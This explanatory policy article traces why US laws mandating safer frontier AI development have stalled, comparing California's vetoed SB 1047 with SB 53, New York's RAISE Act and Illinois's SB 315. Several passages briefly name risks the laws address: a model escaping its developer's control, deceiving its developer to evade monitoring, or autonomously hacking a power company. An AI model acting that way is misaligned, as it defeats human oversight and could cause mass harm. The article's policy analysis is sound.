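# Why laws requiring safer AI model development have been hard to pass

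## What would a law requiring safer AI development require?

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposed laws on the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. Since 2024, legislators in several US states, Congress and the European Union have proposed rules on how developers must build, test, secure and release these models. Their main worry is that a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network, or could escape its developer's control. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that in the United States the strictest proposals had gained little support by June 2026, while more moderate ones had become law.

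Any explanation of that pattern depends on what the bills would have required developers to do, and "AI safety" bills differ greatly in their requirements.

### Frontier models and the points where a law can apply

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, the kind that powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Building one takes so much computing power, money and expertise that only a few companies do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta.

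A developer first trains a model by running a very large body of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's numerical parameters, called weights, until the network performs well. Further rounds of training turn the result into a usable product. Anyone who steals the weights effectively has the model. The developer's staff then use the model internally, often to write code or do research, while they test it. Finally, the developer releases the model by selling access to it or publishing the weights for anyone to download.

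A law can impose duties at any of these points. The choice matters because some dangers arise before a model is released. Thieves can steal the weights, or a model running inside the company can get around the controls on it.

To see how the possible laws differ, suppose a developer finishes training a model that can find flaws in the software a power company uses and write code to exploit them, so that an attacker with access to the model could break into the company's network. Such a model is plausible. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, and CSIS notes that the model can reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own.

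### Four kinds of law

Harm laws, which target one specific injury or use of AI, constrain developers the least. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. In the power company's case, a harm law would punish the break-in, which US law already does regardless of the tools the hacker used. The developer would not have to do anything beforehand.

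Some measures are hard to place inside or outside this category. The SAFE KIDS Act, a Senate bill, addresses only the risks chatbots pose to children, but it would require design guardrails and parental settings, according to *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Liability rules are also hard to classify. They apply after harm occurs, but a developer that expects to pay for a blackout caused by its model has a reason to test whether the model could cause one.

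Disclosure duties require a developer to publish or report what it does about safety, without prescribing what it must do. The leading example is California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's weights, and how it handles risks from using its models internally.

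For the model that can hack the power company, the duties would fall at several moments:

- The framework has to be public and current, with a review at least once a year.
- When the developer releases the model, or before, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.
- Roughly every three months it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
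- If a serious incident occurs, it has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

None of this obliges the developer to make the model safer than it had planned. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025), described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, without setting particular standards for the answer. A developer must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false statements about it, but a company with a thin framework could probably comply by doing very little. Enforcement also requires someone to notice a breach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that favors stricter rules, objected that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers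 and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

Required procedures and audits are meant to close that gap. The law makes the developer take specified steps and may require an outsider to check that it did. Illinois enacted the first US audit mandate of this type, SB 315, in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in January 2028. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the example, if the developer's framework promised to test the model's hacking skills and to block dangerous requests, the auditor would check whether it had done both. Since the audit is annual, it might well come months after release.

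How much an audit constrains a developer depends on what the auditor has to judge. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. A federal discussion draft from 2026, the Great American AI Act, went further. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that under the draft a licensed verifier would return every six months, see unredacted documents, and judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate for catastrophic risks. A developer that faithfully applied weak safeguards against hacking would probably pass the Illinois audit and fail the federal one.

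Required safety standards and licensing constrain developers most. The government decides how safe a model must be, and under a licensing rule the developer may not release a model, or in some versions train it, without official approval. No US statute imposes either requirement on frontier models, but some bills would. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two from the first week of December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release, hold models to government standards, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous.

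Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model's hacking ability before the developer's engineers could use it, and a bad enough result could keep it off the market. Most of the draft's measures, including this testing, would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost immediately. Standards could also cover how a model works internally, for example by requiring that its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, stay readable to inspectors.

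Something close to licensing already happens without a statute. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and launched it broadly only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress describes this as formalizing government approval for the release of frontier models. Unlike a licensing law, the practice has no criteria set by a legislature, and a later administration could drop it.

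Development mandates are legal duties on how a developer builds, tests, secures or gets approval for a model. They include audits, required procedures, standards and licences, and they apply before anyone has been harmed. Most of the political fight is over whether laws should go beyond disclosure and impose these duties. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask that the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. They warned that transparency alone would keep falling short.

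### Which developers and which dangers count

Nearly all of these laws apply only above a size threshold. SB 53 has two, one for training compute and one for revenue. A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). This is the total number of operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, not the number per second. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would need nearly four months to reach that total. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

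Only developers above both thresholds have the full set of duties. A company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations but falls below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but it does not need a framework. New York's final law uses the same two thresholds. A federal bill from July 2026 also uses the 10^26 figure (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

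Compute is a useful threshold for lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training begins and so know whether the law will apply. But it is a crude measure of danger. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. For example, a small model built only to break into industrial networks could threaten a power company even if its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

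Outsiders also have trouble telling which companies are above the threshold. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says that SB 53 covers companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, counted three models above the threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and concluded that the law would in practice apply to those two companies. Those are outside estimates of training compute, so CSIS's count is weak evidence that the other companies are exempt.

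US frontier bills also limit the type of danger they cover, mostly to catastrophic risk. AGORA's text of SB 53 gives a typical definition. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, and the Great American AI Act draft omitted the single-incident condition.

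Whether the power company's case counts depends on these details. If the model carries out the attack by itself and the resulting blackout kills more than 50 people, the risk qualifies. If a human hacker directs the model at each step, it apparently does not, because the clause on expert help covers only the four types of weapon and the clause on cyberattacks requires that no human be meaningfully in charge. On a strict reading, then, the duties described above would require the developer to account for the risk that the model attacks on its own, but not the risk that it helps a hacker. The single-incident condition also excludes harm that builds up. A thousand separate intrusions costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage without meeting the definition. The condition likewise excludes sexual deepfakes and most harm that chatbots do to children, which is part of why legislators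 deal with those in separate bills.

### How a bill dies, and what counts as success

A US bill can fail at four main stages. A committee in the first chamber can vote it down or, more often, never take it up. If the committee approves it, it needs a majority on that chamber's floor. The second chamber then repeats both steps, and the two chambers must agree on the same text. Finally, the governor or the president can veto it, and overriding a veto usually takes two thirds of both chambers. SB 1047 reached the governor's desk before it failed. SB 53 became law in under nine months. According to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), it was introduced on January 7, 2025, passed the state Senate on May 28 and the Assembly on September 12, and was enacted on September 29.

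Congressional procedure is another obstacle. Most contested bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the December 2026 bills. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, a text that its sponsors circulate for comment before formally introducing it.

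A bill can also survive all of this but lose its substance to amendments meant to win over opponents. Counting every signed bill as a success would therefore make development mandates look more successful than they have been. A better test is whether a bill becomes law with its main binding duty intact, and a bill that passes without that duty counts as a partial failure.

Illinois's SB 315 passes this test because the signed law includes the audit requirement. New York's RAISE Act partially fails because its first version required third-party evaluation of models, but the signed version, as CSIS reports, does not. California's SB 53 is harder to classify because its January text had no audit requirement to lose. Legislators added one in July 2025, to begin in 2030, and had removed it by September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the audit among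 the provisions cut to address opponents' concerns. SB 53 is therefore also a partial failure, since the test should count requirements that legislators add and then give up to opponents.

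## What did California's SB 1047 demand, and why was it vetoed?

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have imposed safety procedures, outside audits and a legal standard of care on frontier developers, and it would have banned the release of a model that posed too great a risk. It was therefore a development mandate, though it did not require developers to get a license. Both chambers of the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

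### Which models and harms the bill covered

The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, training it further on new data, took on the developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. No model had reached the bill's threshold when the Assembly voted, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

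A state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year starting in 2027. The dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation, so the law would not have covered a cheap model, however dangerous it was.

Most of the duties depended on the bill's definition of a "critical harm". The definition covered mass casualties, a term the bill did not define, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Any other harm of comparable severity also counted.

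For the model that can hack a power company, SB 1047's definition covered more than the one California later enacted in SB 53. It included attacks for which a model merely supplied precise instructions, so a developer would have had to plan for human hackers as well as for a model acting alone. It also counted damage from a series of attacks, while SB 53 counts only damage from a single incident.

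### What developers would have had to do

Before training started, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by well-funded professional hackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant promptly stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. When deciding whether to order a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure.

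The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harms, how the tests accounted for later modifications of the model, and when the company would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. The developer had to make a senior employee responsible for compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and give the attorney general the full version on request.

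Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited both the release and that internal use.

The general standard was "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence law, which means acting as a reasonable person would have in the same position. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. A developer with weaker precautions than its rivals would therefore have had a harder time defending itself if something went wrong.

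From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, and the developer would have published a redacted copy of the audit report. An executive at least as senior as the chief technology officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

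The bill also placed duties on owners of large computing clusters. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full theoretical capacity. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the owner had to record the customer's identity, payment details and purpose, and judge whether the customer meant to train such a model. The owner also had to be able to cut the customer off.

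The bill's whistleblower protection was unusually broad. A developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner that it was breaking the law, or punish them for it. The bill also protected employees who warned of an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and nobody had broken any law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers counted as employees.

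The attorney general would have enforced these requirements in court. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. Without harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could still have asked for an injunction, a court order to stop or fix the violation, but could not have collected those penalties.

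### What the amendments changed

The bill became stricter in some respects before it was softened. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint about an exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. Developers had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, which the Chamber called a catch-22 because they could not test a model that did not yet exist. The committee responded by removing the exemption, so that every covered model would need a protocol and a risk assessment. It also made audits mandatory. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model, which comes fairly close to licensing by a private body. The final bill instead required annual audits, which would have begun two years earlier but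 were no longer a condition of release.

The main concessions came in August, shortly before the final votes. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups that sponsored the bill. The most important were these:

| Subject | Before August | In the final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No division; an existing agency takes over its main tasks |
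| Civil penalties on developers | Possible without harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Compliance filings | Penalty of perjury for false statements | No new criminal liability |
| Pricing | Uniform public prices for models and cloud computing | No pricing rules |
| Fine-tuning | Compute threshold only | Compute threshold plus a $10 million minimum |
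| Safety tests | Specific tests listed before training | Tests recorded before release |

In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) had asked for all of these changes in some form, and other groups wanted some of them too. Calvin credited start-ups and larger companies with getting the pricing rules removed, and presented the fine-tuning change as protection for open-source developers, who build on models whose weights anyone can download.

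Anthropic objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state decides what a good protocol looks like and sues companies that fall short before anything has gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew enough to write such rules. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the first attempt to apply it to a product had exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic proposed requiring companies to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but letting them choose its contents. A company would share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. The publication and honesty requirements are close to what California enacted a year later in SB 53.

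Wiener did not accept all of Anthropic's requests. The final bill kept the customer checks, which Anthropic thought duplicated federal rules, and the catch-all category of critical harm, which it found vague. It also kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. The attorney general could still seek injunctions, so some enforcement before harm occurred remained possible.

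### Who supported the bill

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In its analysis, the Assembly committee defended the requirements as "not onerous", because they applied only to very expensive models and largely matched procedures that the developers already claimed to follow. Assemblyman Devon Mathis, one of the few Republican supporters, told colleagues that the technology industry should have to follow some kind of rule. ABC News quoted him warning about the loss of power grids and water systems.

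After the amendments, Anthropic came close to supporting the bill. In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It most valued the duty to publish protocols, because some companies had none and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. It thought a company of its size could manage the costs. It still worried that vague language on audits might bring back the prescriptive enforcement it had opposed. It also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's proponents, who it thought had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

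AI researchers disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, urged its passage. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed it because she thought it would hurt open-source development and academic research. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology.

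Supporters also pointed to opinion polls. In a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Calvin claimed that the vast majority of Californians supported the bill, and support was even higher among tech workers, according to the release. The California Chamber of Commerce had a poll with the opposite result, but in its question the Chamber warned of large fines for start-ups and of companies leaving the state. Supporters' polls tended to describe safety tests for dangerous systems. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so their answers are better evidence of how they reacted to these descriptions than of their views on the bill.

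### Who opposed it

OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture capital firms opposed the bill. According to ABC News, they all argued that safety rules should come from the federal government. OpenAI (2024) made that case in a letter to Wiener. It was content for states to legislate on deepfakes and biased hiring, but argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security. Federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, it said, and states would dilute that expertise by competing for the same few specialists. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right. The letter mentions the safety protocols and the state board that would oversee the rules, but it objects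 to a state being in charge of them and hardly discusses what they would require.

Anthropic agreed that the federal government might be best placed to handle these risks. It differed from OpenAI mainly in doubting that Congress would act in time, and so far Congress has not acted.

NVCA (2024), the venture capital trade association, warned of severe unintended consequences for innovation and California's economy. A joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, acknowledged the amendments but argued that they could not fix the bill's basic flaw of regulating the development of models instead of their misuse. Any amendment that met this objection would have made it a fundamentally different bill.

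The most politically awkward opposition came from Wiener's own party. Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Newsom on August 15 with their concerns. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had already written to Wiener, in a letter posted by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She argued that the science of AI safety was at an early stage and that there were no standardized tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm. She also thought the bill prioritized hypothetical disasters over existing problems such as discrimination and sexual deepfakes. She expected companies to stop publishing model weights if they could be liable for what other people did with them.

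Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still wanted the legislature to reject the bill after the August amendments. In a letter to the Assembly speaker four days after the committee adopted the changes, they welcomed the new public reports and supported the whistleblower protections. They acknowledged that they had fought to protect California's privacy and clean air rules from federal interference, but argued that the state should defer to Congress in this case. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "ill-informed" (KQED, *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*).

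### The votes

Opposition in the legislature grew as the bill became weaker. The state Senate first passed it 32 to 1 on May 21, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the final version 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. KQED initially reported only 41 votes in favor in the Assembly, presumably because members there can add their votes after the roll call.

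The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. To override the veto, supporters would have needed 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. They had enough in the Senate but were six short in the Assembly. No override vote took place, and the last entry in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* still lists the veto as awaiting consideration.

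### The reasons Newsom gave

In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected first to the bill's thresholds. He argued that they missed small but dangerous models and could give the public a "false sense of security".

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people use a model. He said its standards did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He was right that the duties depended on the model and not its use, but they fell on the developer. A business that used a covered model to summarize its email would have had no duties unless it had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning the model.

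Newsom also wanted better evidence. He would not accept a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, by which he seems to have meant a study of what models can do and how fast they are improving. As an example of the right approach, he cited guidance that the federal US AI Safety Institute was then preparing. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider that same guidance and the state's audit rules to be consistent with it.

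Newsom's veto message mentions harm to innovation but does not discuss the audits, the liability rules or the effect on open-source models, which had taken up much of the debate. Newsom also rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve, and he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

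The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that, on the same day, Newsom announced he had enlisted leading experts to help the state. They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. According to a later release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group was to help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on the kind of analysis Newsom had found missing in his veto message. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, helped lead the group. Its report became the starting point for SB 53.

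### The causes that others inferred

Many observers attribute the veto to pressure from the technology industry, and the Los Angeles Times headline suggests the same. The circumstances are consistent with this explanation. Most of the leading developers opposed the bill, and Newsom's veto message opens by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He was willing to regulate the industry, having signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month, but he described those bills as addressing specific, known risks, and some covered subjects, such as deepfakes, that OpenAI had been happy to leave to the states. This evidence does not prove that lobbying decided the veto, because a governor who sincerely preferred to regulate uses of AI would have acted the same way.

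The evidence that congressional Democrats influenced the veto is somewhat better. Newsom's case for evidence-based rules closely follows Lofgren's, and her August letter and his veto message both contain the phrase "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The phrase is bland enough to be a coincidence, but it suggests that whoever drafted the message had read her letter. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she welcomed the decision and repeated that any framework should rest on empirical data. KQED also raised the question of Pelosi's motives, at a time when political observers expected Wiener to run for her House seat, but this is speculation and does little to explain Newsom's decision.

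SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is probably the best evidence of why he vetoed SB 1047. It keeps the compute threshold he had criticized, and it also applies regardless of how a model is used. If those had been his decisive objections, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The main difference is that SB 53 has no audits, no general duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. This suggests that the binding duties in SB 1047 troubled him more than the thresholds did, though the comparison is not conclusive because other things had changed by then, including the arrival of the working group's report.

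## What did the states enact instead?

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 the following July. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois copied much of it word for word. Illinois also added an audit requirement, which legislators in California and New York had dropped.

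### What the three laws require

All three laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds, and each mainly requires developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics the framework must address, and the other two states use almost the same list. New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is slightly more demanding because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it.

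So far developers have had to follow only the California law, which took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it in May 2026, requires large developers to register from 2027 and to have a framework and an audit from 2028.

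| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
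| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws define an incident narrowly, which matters more than their deadlines. If thieves steal the weights of the model that can hack a power company, the developer has to report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies when a developer loses control of a model. No injury is required when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The broader version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would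 have required a report within 72 hours of a theft that clearly increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

California and Illinois forbid developers to punish employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The protections apply only to "covered employees", whom the Illinois bill defines as staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found a danger would have to rely on general whistleblower law. SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers too.

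The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. An Illinois developer that skipped its audit would risk at most $1 million the first time. The fines for missing reports apply only to large developers, so a smaller company with a frontier model must report incidents but faces no such fine if it fails to.

New York and Illinois also prohibit large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current registration listing their owners and contacts. This resembles licensing, but the state does not judge whether the model is safe, and the fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day. New York's more significant addition is probably its new office's power to write rules, including further reporting and publication requirements. The office could make the law stricter without another legislative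 vote, though judging by the text, its rules would add disclosure requirements rather than limits on models.

### What happened to the stronger provisions

Most of the provisions that made SB 1047 a development mandate reappeared in later drafts, but only the audit requirement became law, and only in Illinois.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
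|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Added in July 2025, to start in 2030; gone by September | In the first draft; gone by June 2025 | Yearly from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Passed in June 2025; gone in the 2026 amendment | No |
| Liability: maximum fines | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million | First draft: 5% of total computing cost, then 15%. June 2025: $10 million, then $30 million. Final: $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
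| Coverage of cheaper models | Fine-tuned versions costing over $10 million | A draft told the attorney general to propose rules for smaller developers if needed; gone from the final law | Distilled models; from June 2025 only those costing over $5 million; gone in the 2026 amendment | No |

The shutdown duty had the least support. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included it, and noted that it went well beyond anything negotiators had considered for the EU's AI Act.

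New York's bill lost its other provisions in two stages. The version introduced in the State Assembly required annual audits and protected whistleblowers, including contractors. It also let courts hold affiliated companies liable if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid paying. Legislators removed all of these provisions before they passed the bill and it reached Hochul. CSIS attributes the loss of the audit requirement to industry opposition but doesn't name the companies or groups responsible.

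The bill the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was still a development mandate. It required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place and prohibited them from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The AI Alliance, an industry group, objected that developers could not foresee every harmful use of their products. According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the group predicted that companies would withhold advanced models from New York.

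Hochul signed the bill on the condition that legislators amend it to be closer to California's law, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment replaced the text they had passed with one modeled on SB 53, removing the release ban and the general duty to have safeguards. For a developer that had spent $2 billion on computing power to train its frontier models, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million in the first draft to $10 million in June 2025, and then to $1 million.

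The same amendment removed distilled models, which are smaller models trained with the help of a larger one, from the law. CSIS thinks New York probably included them because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap Chinese model that surprised the industry in January 2025, and dropped them because other techniques could also produce small, dangerous models. Hochul's condition is a simpler explanation, since the amendment replaced the whole article. The clause would not have reached small companies anyway, because it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models.

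California did not enact even a mild audit requirement. According to the drafts in CalMatters' Digital Democracy archive, the auditor would have checked whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, then sent the attorney general a high-level summary.

Dropping the audit did not end business opposition to SB 53. The California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis still listed the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and six other business groups as opponents on September 9. The list included no AI developers, although several had publicly fought SB 1047. Trade groups may have spoken for some of them. The Assembly passed SB 53 45 to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047.

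Legislators in California and New York gave up the audits, but both legislatures passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed California's bill, and Hochul agreed to sign New York's only if it was rewritten without the ban. The lack of such a law is therefore weak evidence that state legislatures will not vote for one.

### Why the audit survived in Illinois

Illinois enacted an audit requirement no weaker than the one California considered but did not enact. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports any material departures from the law's requirements and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. California's audits would have started two years later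 than Illinois's, and the drafts describe only a summary sent to the attorney general.

The bill does include terms that developers could like. It allows only the state to regulate frontier models, so Chicago cannot write its own rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the bill closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California and New York, which should let companies reuse much of their paperwork. Developers may require auditors to work on their premises and forbid them to copy documents. They may also comply by following a suitable federal law instead, but only if its audit requirements are at least as strict.

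Timing probably helped. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment containing the frontier rules on May 19, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The Senate passed the bill three days later by 52 votes to 5, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*, and by May 29 it had cleared both chambers. In California, by contrast, opponents had most of the summer to work against the audit. The idea of third-party audits was not new to Illinois legislators, though, because Representative Daniel Didech had already proposed them in a House bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

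The vote also came about a month after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because of its hacking abilities. That may have made outside checks easier to defend, though nothing in the bill's text links the two. Two large states, starting with California, had already enacted the rest of the package, so Illinois legislators were arguing over one addition to a familiar law.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) rates the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. It is less clear how hard the large developers fought the audit. Legislators had an alternative more favorable to developers, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham had introduced in February. Unlike SB 315, it would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and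 a transparency report.

Illinois differed most clearly from California and New York in how its governor handled the bill. Pritzker said he would sign it as soon as it passed, and he did so without demanding a rewrite. At the signing, he said that Congress and the president had failed to act because many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. The bill's supporters wanted to set a national standard through the states. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois.

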